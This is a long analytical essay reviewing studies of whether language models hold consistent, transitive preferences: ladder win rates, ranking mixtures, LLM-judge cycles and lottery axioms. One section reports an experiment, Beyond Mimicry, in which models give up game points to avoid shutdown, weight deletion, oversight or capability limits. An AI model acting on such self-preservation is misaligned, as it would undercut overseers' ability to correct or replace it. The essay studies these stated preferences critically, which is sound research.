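GLM-4.5 Base, a version trained only to continue text, scored 10.1%. MINT Lab calls this strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many possible personas, from which later training selects. But if every persona had a transitive ranking and preferred the better steps, this view would imply that the combined win rate never falls, because any persona that preferred A to B would also prefer A⁺ to B. This holds whatever the proportions of the personas. The win rate could fall only if some personas ordered the steps differently or had intransitive preferences, and the researchers did not measure how well the base model orders the steps.

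The scoring method offers a simpler explanation. The researchers counted the other models' answers but scored the base model from its token probabilities. Counts often tie, which passes the test, but probabilities almost always differ slightly, so a fall from 0.613 to 0.612 would fail. Among the 16 configurations, the base model had the second-highest share of significant upward trends (87.4%) and the second-closest fit to a smoothed curve, although its held-out answers were the hardest to predict. According to an appendix, its curves had a strong trend in the wrong direction, but this contradicts the trend test, which counts only upward trends.

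### Near-identical answers and flat curves

Chance alone could make a flat curve fall at some step. If a model were equally likely to choose either option at every step, and its 20 answers per step were independent, its curve would fall at least once about 99.8% of the time.

At temperature 0, however, repeated answers are nearly always the same, so the 20 trials amount to about two observations, one for each presentation order, and the win rates tend to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Flat curves then pass easily because their points tie. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 0.5 at every step and score 100%. The repetition also exaggerates the significance of the trend test, which treats all 20 answers as separate evidence. If the model changes its answer in one presentation order, the test counts ten changed answers. Answers given after reasoning may vary more, since small differences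 early in the reasoning can grow.

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity but the smallest share of significant upward trends, 58.0%, and its average curve was nearly flat. It probably passed many comparisons because it gave the same answer at every step. Giving the same answer can be sensible, since someone might put saving a life above ten minutes of any degree of happiness. But it means a model's score depends partly on how closely the fixed alternatives match the ladders in value.

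A curve that stays near one half through several clear improvements may instead indicate a preferential gap, as in the small-improvement test. Ladders could measure how large an improvement must be before the model favors the improved option, if researchers reported the two presentation orders separately to rule out position bias.

The paper's other tests answer some objections. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the better step in 99.0% of direct comparisons and made no mistakes on 70 of the 100 ladders. Yet only 41.3% of its curves never fell, so disagreement about the order of the steps can't explain most of its failures. The prediction test also shows that the models didn't ignore the steps. But the close fit of the smoothed curves supports the objection that many falls were small.

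Ajayi and colleagues also argue that random noise would affect all topics equally. Without reasoning, the average score was 68% for ladders about life and species but 38% for ladders about personal freedom. This difference does not rule out noise, which causes more falls when the options are closely matched. The two categories also contain only four and three ladders, respectively.

Changes in wording may explain some of the falls. In one example from the presentation, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, and the ladder's win rate fell between steps 3 and 4 and again between steps 6 and 7. Step 4 is the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", while Claude's versions on either side are much longer and more detailed. The model may have favoured the more detailed descriptions, but this would not explain the second fall, because step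 7 is the longest. If falls were unusually common between steps 3 and 4 across the 100 ladders, wording would be a likely cause.

### Raising the stakes of shutdown and deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a similar method to look for consistent preferences about what might happen to the model itself. They told models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Choosing 3 also brought an unwelcome outcome, such as shutdown, with an intensity from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). A model that cared about avoiding shutdown should give up the extra point once the intensity became high enough.

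The other unwelcome outcomes were deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, a loss of computing power and restrictions on its capabilities. The scale for deletion gave its probability instead of its severity. A sixth version offered free time as a reward for choosing 2. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 50 answers at each of the 11 intensities. They could not carry out the threats or deliver the free time, so the answers are stated preferences.

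Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship between intensity and choice. The researchers then classified the combinations by the size and shape of the change.

| Classification | Combinations | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1 | Large, gradual, significant change that never reverses |
| Threshold | 4 | At least medium-sized, significant change that never reverses |
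| Weak | 17 | Other significant changes of at least small size |
| No trade-off | 26 | Everything else |

Mikaelson and colleagues count only the five adaptive and threshold results as coherent preferences. The adaptive result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions. Three of the four threshold results concerned deletion. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, stopped choosing 3 at any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a chance of up to 40% and refused at 50% or more. The fourth was GPT-4o's response to losing computing power.

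Some responses labeled "weak" were very strong. As the threat of capability restrictions grew, the share of GPT-4o's answers that chose 3 varied by 90 percentage points, compared with 98 points for Gemini on the same task. GPT-4o's result counts as weak because its curve reversed direction at some point, but with 50 answers per intensity, small reversals can easily arise by chance. The scale in this task was also confusing, because the prompt described 10 as "the longest shutdown imaginable" although the threat was a loss of capabilities.

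The absence of a trade-off also does not show that a model lacks consistent preferences. In 14 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off, the choices did not change across the 11 intensities. A model that followed the prompt and always took the three points would produce this pattern, and its preferences would be transitive.

To test whether models avoided the threats only to keep earning points in later rounds, Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence saying that this was the final round. Models with that motive should then have been more willing to choose 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and GPT-4o gave up the extra point at a lower level of oversight than before, the opposite of the prediction. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers interpret as partial support for the strategic explanation. But they had collected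 only ten answers per intensity instead of 50, and the estimated effect had barely shrunk. The original prompts had not mentioned later rounds either, so the added sentence may not have changed much.

Gemini's one adaptive result also dropped to weak in the smaller sample, which had ten answers per intensity. The estimated effect of each extra unit of capability restriction barely changed (from −0.72 to −0.73 on the log-odds scale), but the curve was no longer monotone.

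## One noisy ranking or several rankings

A cycle in a model's choices, or a fall in its win rate on a ladder, can come from a single ranking that the model applies noisily, or from several rankings that each guide some of its answers. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the second explanation. Chawla and colleagues report that mixtures of rankings often predict models' choices better than a single ranking, whereas Wasson and colleagues found that the moral choices of five models seldom fitted any mixture.

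### How voting produces cycles

The idea that several rankings could produce a cycle comes from the theory of elections. In Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century, three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce a majority cycle, in which two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

One person can do the same thing by treating criteria as voters. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who choose by many criteria should be expected to form cycles. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage candidates, in an experiment retold by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*

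| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Candidate A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth. Of the 62 students, 17 chose in a cycle, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. If both directions of the cycle had been equally likely, the chance of all 17 going this way would have been one in 131,072. The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

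Several rankings could shape a model's answers in two ways. If the model weighs all three criteria in every answer and goes with the majority, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. If it instead picks one criterion at random for each answer, it will make each of these choices two-thirds of the time. Only the second pattern is a mixture of rankings. The mixture inequality requires P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) to be at most 1. The value is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 under majority rule and exactly 1 when the criterion is picked at random.

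### A test for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items two at a time, choosing the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars.

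To measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the researchers first computed each item's Borda count, its average win rate against the other 49. They then put every three items in order of their Borda counts, so that A has the highest and C the lowest, and calculated

max( max(P(AB), P(BC)) − P(AC), 0 ).

For each triple A, B and C, the shortfall is how far A's win rate against C falls below the larger of the other two win rates. The strong-transitivity deficit is the average shortfall over all 19,600 triples.

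Some deficit would appear by chance even if the model had one ranking, because the researchers estimated each win rate from a limited number of answers. To find out how much, they fitted a curve that predicts the win rate for any pair from the difference between the two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls and two items with equal counts each win half the time. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the simulated deficits with the one they observed.

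In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations. It was also larger when the researchers analysed each of the eight combinations of wording and presentation order separately. The median excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers, whatever the shape of the noise.

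That conclusion is too broad, because it assumes that every item is equally noisy. Chawla and colleagues name Thurstonian models among those that must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and cite the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to 500 outcomes. But that model gives each outcome its own standard deviation, and it can violate strong stochastic transitivity when the standard deviations are very unequal. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, A beats B more than 99.9% of the time and B beats C about 63% of the time, but A beats C only about 75% of the time. This triple has a deficit of about 0.25, even though the model ranks the outcomes in a single order, A, B, C. If one triple in eight looked like this and the rest had no deficit, the average would be about 0.03, which is typical of the excesses that Chawla and colleagues found. Their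 result is therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise, but not against the Thurstonian fit.

A majority cycle would refute that fit, because a Thurstonian model always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Their tables list average deficits, not the number of cycles, so we can't tell how common cycles were.

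A cycle in three single answers is much weaker evidence. Suppose a chooser draws a fresh random value for each option in every comparison and picks the higher one. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) proves that the answers can then form a cycle with probability up to 8/27, or about 30%.

### What fixing the order leaves in

Analysing each presentation order separately does not remove position bias. In one order, the item that came earlier in the researchers' list always appeared first, and in the other it always appeared second. A constant advantage for whichever item appears first can then create a cycle. Suppose X, Y and Z are listed in that order and have scores of 0, 3 and 6, and that appearing first adds 4 points. When the earlier-listed item appears first, X beats Y by 4 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 6, and Z beats X by 6 to 4.

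| Pair, in the order shown | Scores with the bonus | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 4 and 3 | X |
| Y, Z | 7 and 6 | Y |
| X, Z | 4 and 6 | Z |

The model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, although it has one ranking and one bias. When the options in each pair appear in the opposite order, its answers form the ranking Z, Y, X.

Chawla and colleagues also found violations when they pooled the two orders. This simple kind of position bias can't explain that result, because pooling largely cancels the bias. Different rankings under different wordings could explain it, but not the results for a fixed wording. A defender of a single ranking with equal noise would therefore need both explanations, or another one.

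One possible explanation is the random letters used to label the options. According to their published procedure, the researchers drew the letters once for each pair and kept them for every repetition. If a model prefers the letter K to Q, the item labelled K has an advantage in every answer for that pair, in both orders and all four wordings. Such effects would make win rates vary more from pair to pair than the simulations allow for. The researchers say they could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they don't report doing so.

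The simulations also rely on an approximation, because Borda counts reflect gaps in score accurately only when the scores are fairly close together. Suppose two cities always beat the remaining 48, and one of the two beats its counterpart 73% of the time. Their Borda counts differ by less than 0.01, so the curve may predict an almost even split. The test can therefore misjudge how large a deficit one noisy ranking would produce.

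### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

Better predictions would be stronger evidence for several rankings than the failure of one. Chawla and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item x a score θ(x) and sets the probability of choosing x over y at

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(x) − θ(y)))).

A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. They add a chance α that the model ignores the scores and flips a coin, since language models sometimes say that they are choosing at random. Finally, they allow up to five sets of scores, called components. Component k has weight πₖ, its own scores and its own coin-flip rate, so that

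P(x ≻ y) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y)))) ].

Suppose there are two equally weighted components and no coin flips. If x leads y by two points in one component and trails by one point in the other, the model chooses x with probability (0.88 + 0.27)/2, or about 58%.

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose decisions resemble voting, but their formula draws one component for each answer, and that component alone determines the answer. A parliament that voted on every comparison could produce near-certain cycles, as May's students did, but the formula can't produce them.

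The researchers summarise each fit by its effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k. This number is 1 when one component has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. For human answers to the Moral Machine, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.57.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
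| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. The highest numbers are also doubtful, because the model allows at most five components. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

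Eight of the 28 entries are 1.00, yet all eight cases failed the test for a single ranking. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess deficit of any model on half-lives, 0.077, but only one component. The violations in those eight cases must come from something other than several rankings, such as unequal noise, position or labels, which could also have contributed to the violations in the other 20.

To check whether the extra components were fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues split the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four, and predicted the fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin flips. Its advantage over the single ranking was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. The researchers attribute the difference to the fits for jokes and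 populations having close to one component. But nine of those 14 fits had an effective number of components above 1.5, so a fit can have several components and still predict hardly better than a single ranking.

The large gains are the best evidence in the study, because label effects that vary randomly from pair to pair would not help predict a held-out pair. However, the study did not compare the mixture with a Thurstonian model that has a separate standard deviation for each item, so the gains show only that a single ranking with uniform noise is too simple.

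Pairwise answers also can't fully determine which rankings produced them. If a model uses the rankings ABC and CBA equally often, each option in every pair is chosen half the time. The same is true if it uses BAC and CAB equally often, or answers at random. When several explanations fit equally well like this, the result depends on the fitting method's assumptions about how scores and weights are distributed. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the components. One possible check would be to ask a model for many comparisons within a single conversation. If the model picks one of several rankings and keeps it for a while, its answers within one conversation should contain fewer cycles than answers from separate conversations.

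Some of the components have a recognisable meaning. The largest human component on the Moral Machine ranks children and pregnant women high for saving, and executives and criminals low. The second is roughly the opposite, with doctors and executives ranked high. Gemma 4 31B's only component has a correlation of 0.68 with the first human component. Gemma 3 12B's two components resemble neither, and the overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06). Several rankings are unsurprising in the human data because the answers came from many people. For a language model, they would have to come from the answers of a single system.

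### Cities have one correct order

Which of two cities has more people is a factual question, so a model that answers it inconsistently is making mistakes, and it would be odd to credit the model with several systems of values about population. Yet four of the seven models had more than two effective rankings of the cities. Averaged over the models, the effective number of rankings for the two factual tasks (2.4 for half-lives and 2.3 for populations) fell between the numbers for the two subjective tasks (2.8 for the Moral Machine and 2.0 for jokes).

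The errors were concentrated in particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the largest component. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

Uncertainty about a few items is enough to produce even a majority cycle. Suppose a model judges each city's size afresh in every comparison.

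| City | Judged size |
|---|---|
| X | 4 in 62% of answers, 1 in the rest |
| Y | always 3 |
| Z | 2 in 62% of answers, 5 in the rest |

X beats Y in 62% of answers, and Y beats Z in 62%. Z beats X whenever Z is judged to be 5, and also when Z is judged to be 2 and X to be 1, so its total is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.38, or about 62%. These majorities form a cycle that comes only from the AI system's uncertainty about two cities. A Thurstonian model, with its bell-shaped noise, can't produce such a cycle.

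Chawla and colleagues say that several components reflect confusion in the factual tasks and a plurality of values in the moral and aesthetic ones. But the statistics look the same in both kinds of task, and the researchers interpret them differently because of what they know about the tasks. A model could be as confused about where a jaywalking executive belongs in a moral ranking as about the size of Denver. To show that it has several value systems, researchers would need to find many items changing places together in a way that makes moral sense, as they do in the human data.

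### Seven moral principles, one order at a time

Wasson and colleagues looked for rankings in a much smaller set of options. They used short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon. Each violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The model chose the morally worse of two situations. The researchers used six groups of seven situations, graded by how wrong people had judged them, and presented all 21 pairs in each group in both orders. This gave 12 choice sets for each of five models, or 60 in all.

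They read the choice probabilities from the first token of the reply, with reasoning turned off. A choice set fitted a single ranking if the model favoured the higher-ranked situation in every pair, and a decisive ranking if it did so with a probability of at least 90%. For the mixture test, they listed all 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles and used a linear program to check whether any weighted average of them matched the 21 probabilities.

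| Model | Single ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Coin flips would produce a complete ranking of seven options only 0.24% of the time, so 36 out of 60 is far above chance. But reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group.

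That figure combines very small changes with very large ones. In 14 of the 30 combinations, the model's choices fitted a ranking in both orders, so the two published rankings can be compared. GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking twice in two of the 14. In the seven others from GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek, one to three of the 21 pairs changed places. In the five from Llama 4, Gemini or Grok, 17 to 20 pairs did.

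Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so those last five cases are close to complete reversals. A pair swaps places when the model favours the same number, 1 or 2, regardless of which situation has that number, so position must have decided most of these comparisons. The answers could still form a ranking in each presentation order, because a model that always picks the first option ranks the situations in the order the researcher listed them. These five cases account for ten of the 36 choice sets that fitted a single ranking, and one of them counts as decisive. For those three models, passing the test is poor evidence of a moral ranking.

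Position can also cause failures, as in the example with X, Y and Z, so some of the 24 choice sets without a ranking may have an underlying ranking. But position can't easily explain a cycle that appears in both orders. In the second severity group, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had exactly one inconsistent triple, and it was the same triple for both models in both orders. The three situations were a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. This triple is the study's best candidate for a real majority cycle, although the published table doesn't show how far the probabilities were from one half.

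### What pooling does

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 choice sets, as many studies of models' values do. After averaging, the answers of four of the five models, all but Llama 4, fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four models ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini's averaged answers fitted a mixture although none of its 12 separate choice sets did.

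Averaging across conditions makes the mixture test easier to pass. The average of two mixtures is always another mixture, so a model that passes in every condition also passes when the conditions are pooled. Pooling can also hide failures. If a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in one condition, and always does the reverse in another, it fails in both, but its average choice rate is one half for every pair, which fits a mixture perfectly.

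For a single ranking, pooling can work in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | ranking ABC |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | ranking BCA |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | cycle |

The researchers say the pooled rankings are an artefact and match none of the separate ones, but in their table, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth severity group.

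"Artefact" may also be too harsh a word for the result of averaging over presentation orders. If a model has weak moral preferences and a strong position bias, the average over the two orders can reveal preferences that neither order shows alone. Averaging over severity groups is harder to defend, because it combines answers about different situations. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and severity groups at once. Averaging the two orders within each severity group would show which step created the agreement.

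The agreement between models may also reflect the severity of the violations rather than moral principles. In all six groups, people had rated the violation of physical care as more serious than the violation of loyalty, so a model that judged only severity would also tend to put physical care above loyalty.

### Why one study favours mixtures and the other rejects them

The studies used different models and very different options, but more importantly, they tested mixtures against different standards. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than one Bradley–Terry ranking, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether it matches the probabilities exactly. A mixture can predict much better than a single ranking and still not match the probabilities exactly.

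| | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choices | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 1.08 |
| A nearby mixture | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.927 | 1.00 |

The model's choices violate the mixture inequality, but the mixture in the second row predicts each of them to within three percentage points.

The exact test is especially strict when a model is nearly certain. If P(AB) and P(BC) are both 0.999, P(AC) must be at least 0.998. A model that chose A over C 95% of the time would have a decisive ranking and still fail. At least three of the eight decisive choice sets did fail the mixture test. First-token probabilities reveal these small departures, which chance variation would hide in a sample of answers. The paper leaves the numerical tolerance of its test blank, so readers can't tell how small a departure counted as a failure.

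Chawla and colleagues also pooled sampled answers from both orders and four wordings before fitting their mixtures, and some of their models reasoned before answering. Pooling moves choice probabilities closer to those a mixture allows. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their data, four of the five models passed, so the two studies hardly conflict on pooled answers.

The failures in the second study don't favour a single noisy ranking of the usual kind either. Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models are both mixtures in the sense of the exact test, so the 47 choice sets that failed are incompatible with one Bradley–Terry ranking, with Chawla and colleagues' five components, and with the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, at least as exact descriptions of answers in a single presentation order. A model that adds a position effect to one ranking might describe many of these sets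 better, but neither study fitted one.

### Cycles among model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and if its judgments are cyclic, the resulting ranking is unreliable. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare other models' answers to the same instructions, and averaged the judgments over both answer orders. For four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments violated transitivity on 4–8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21–23%, close to the 25% that coin flips produce. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three judgments depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where answer order affected none of its judgments, so order was not the only cause.

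The strict cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of 20 models over all the instructions. But only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which model served as the common opponent. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, GPT-4o won 68% with Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4-Turbo won 72% with Claude 3 Opus. A Bradley–Terry model predicts 68% for the last figure, but strong stochastic transitivity allows 72%, so this departs only very mildly from a single ranking.

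Asking the judge to reason first reduced its position bias but produced more cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect when ten models judged the coherence of summaries. The share of five-summary sets without a cycle fell for every model, for example from 91% to 65% for Llama 3 8B. Some of the consistency without reasoning may have come from position, since reversing the order of the summaries changed several models' direct answers on about 40% of pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a different standard each time it reasons, which would mean it switches between rankings. The written reasons could help test this, and Chawla and colleagues propose analysing them to see whether their components correspond to anything in the models' reasoning.

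## Lotteries and menus: independence and the effect of added options

A model whose pairwise choices never form a cycle may still choose differently when a researcher adds something that should make no difference. This could be a prize that two lotteries share, which the independence axiom treats as irrelevant, or an extra option on a menu. Models score much worse on tests with extra options than on tests of transitivity, but the two kinds of score are harder to compare than they seem.

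### The Allais paradox

Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. In it, people choose between lotteries L₁ and L₂, and then between L₃ and L₄. Each lottery is a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of dollars.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L₂ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| L₃ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| L₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

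Most people choose L₁ and L₃. L₁ avoids L₂'s 1% risk of winning nothing. In the other pair they will probably win nothing either way, so they accept a 10% chance instead of 11% in return for a much larger prize. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the economists Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow were among those who chose this way when Allais presented the problem at a meeting in 1952.

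No utility function allows both choices, as *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows. If L₁ has the higher expected utility in the first pair, then

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

If L₃ has the higher expected utility in the other pair, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1),

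and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities are.

In the table, L₁ and L₂ pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do L₃ and L₄. Without those tickets, both choices are between a certain million and ten chances in eleven of winning five million. Under independence, the shared tickets can't affect the choice, so anyone who takes L₁ should also take L₄. Taking L₁ and L₃ is therefore usually described as a violation of independence, but *On rereading Savage* argues that it can also count as a violation of a continuity axiom.

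People make a similar switch in simpler problems. Many prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each lottery in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of playing the corresponding option in the first. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) treats this common ratio effect as one case of a wider pattern, in which people reverse a choice after each lottery is mixed with a worse certain outcome.

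### Whether violating independence is a mistake

Allais thought the common choices were reasonable. Leonard Savage made them too, although they contradict his own theory of expected utility. After laying the lotteries out as tickets, he decided that he really preferred L₄ to L₃ and had made an error.

Many decision theorists side with Allais. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about the spread of a lottery's outcomes, not only their average utility. In her theory, a lottery is worth the utility of its worst prize plus the gain from each better prize, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to gains she is unlikely to get. Suppose she assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, one million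 and five million.

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1 | 1 |
| L₂ | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| L₃ | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |
| L₄ | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |

She chooses L₁ and L₃ by a fixed rule that also gives her a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries. An independence failure, unlike a cycle, is therefore compatible with stable preferences.

A defender of expected utility can also accept the choices by redescribing the outcomes, as Broome does for apparent failures of transitivity. Winning nothing in L₂ means having turned down a guaranteed million, so it may be worse than winning nothing in L₃. This defence is harder to apply to a language model, which won't receive the money and has no later moment at which to regret the choice.

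A model that chose L₁ and L₃ might be cautious about risk, like Buchak's agent, or it might have made an arithmetic mistake. As with Tversky's gambles, it might also be repeating an answer from its training data, so lotteries with unfamiliar prizes and probabilities would be a better test. Random mistakes should then produce reversals in both directions. If the model is cautious about risk, the reversals should go mostly in one direction, and a single function r should fit its answers.

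### Questions with a correct answer

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), an early set of rationality tests, listed 64 skills of a rational economic agent and tested 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each question had exactly one correct answer. Where the axioms allowed more than one answer, the researchers counted the risk-neutral one as correct, so a risk-averse model with perfectly consistent preferences would lose marks. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models tested, all now obsolete, and those with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing.

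STEER has two skills named "independence", but both concern whether a third option changes the choice between two others. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence axiom about mixing lotteries, along with the other three axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | What a model had to do | Told to maximise money? |
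|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Give the same answer to a pair in both orders | Not necessarily |
| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs without forming a cycle | Not necessarily |
| Continuity | Switch only once between a sure sum and a lottery as the odds change | Yes |
| Independence | Keep its choice between two lotteries after both are mixed with a third | Yes |

Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than those that did not, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

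For continuity and independence, however, telling a model to maximise money makes the test largely one of arithmetic rather than preference. A model that calculates expected payouts correctly will satisfy independence automatically. In Allais's problem, the expected payouts of L₁ to L₄ are 1, 1.39, 0.5 and 0.11 million, so the model would choose L₂ and L₃ and would not show the paradox.

The sample question for independence is even easier. The choice is between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good however the draw turns out, so Buchak's agent and Allais's subjects would choose it too. Questions like this one therefore don't distinguish a model that follows independence from one that violates it in the usual human way.

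The continuity test has a different problem in that it cannot detect violations of continuity. It compares $20 with a lottery between $30 and $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A model that switches back and forth is inconsistent, because it rejects a lottery even though it accepts one with worse odds. But it may still satisfy continuity, which requires only that some exact probability makes the lottery as good as the $20. As Andrews points out, continuity conditions place no restriction on a finite list of choices.

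The transitivity questions can also be easy to pass. In one sample triple, the options are lying, which saves a life, telling the truth, which results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death. A model that prefers the lie to both alternatives can't have cyclic preferences, however it ranks the other two.

Even simple questions with no stated goal may not reveal a preference. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, its reasoning said that it could not receive money and that the correct answer was probably "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30. Much of the reasoning was about which answer the questioner expected.

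Other experiments by Tak and colleagues left the goal open and are more informative about risk. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before choosing between gambles and sure sums, it followed expected payouts closely, which is consistent with independence. But it strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. If it kept this preference whichever side of the bet won, no probabilities would fit its choices, because each side of the unknown bet would need a chance below 50%. Arithmetic alone doesn't explain such a preference, but caution about unknown odds is common in people and in the text that models learn from.

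### What an added option may change

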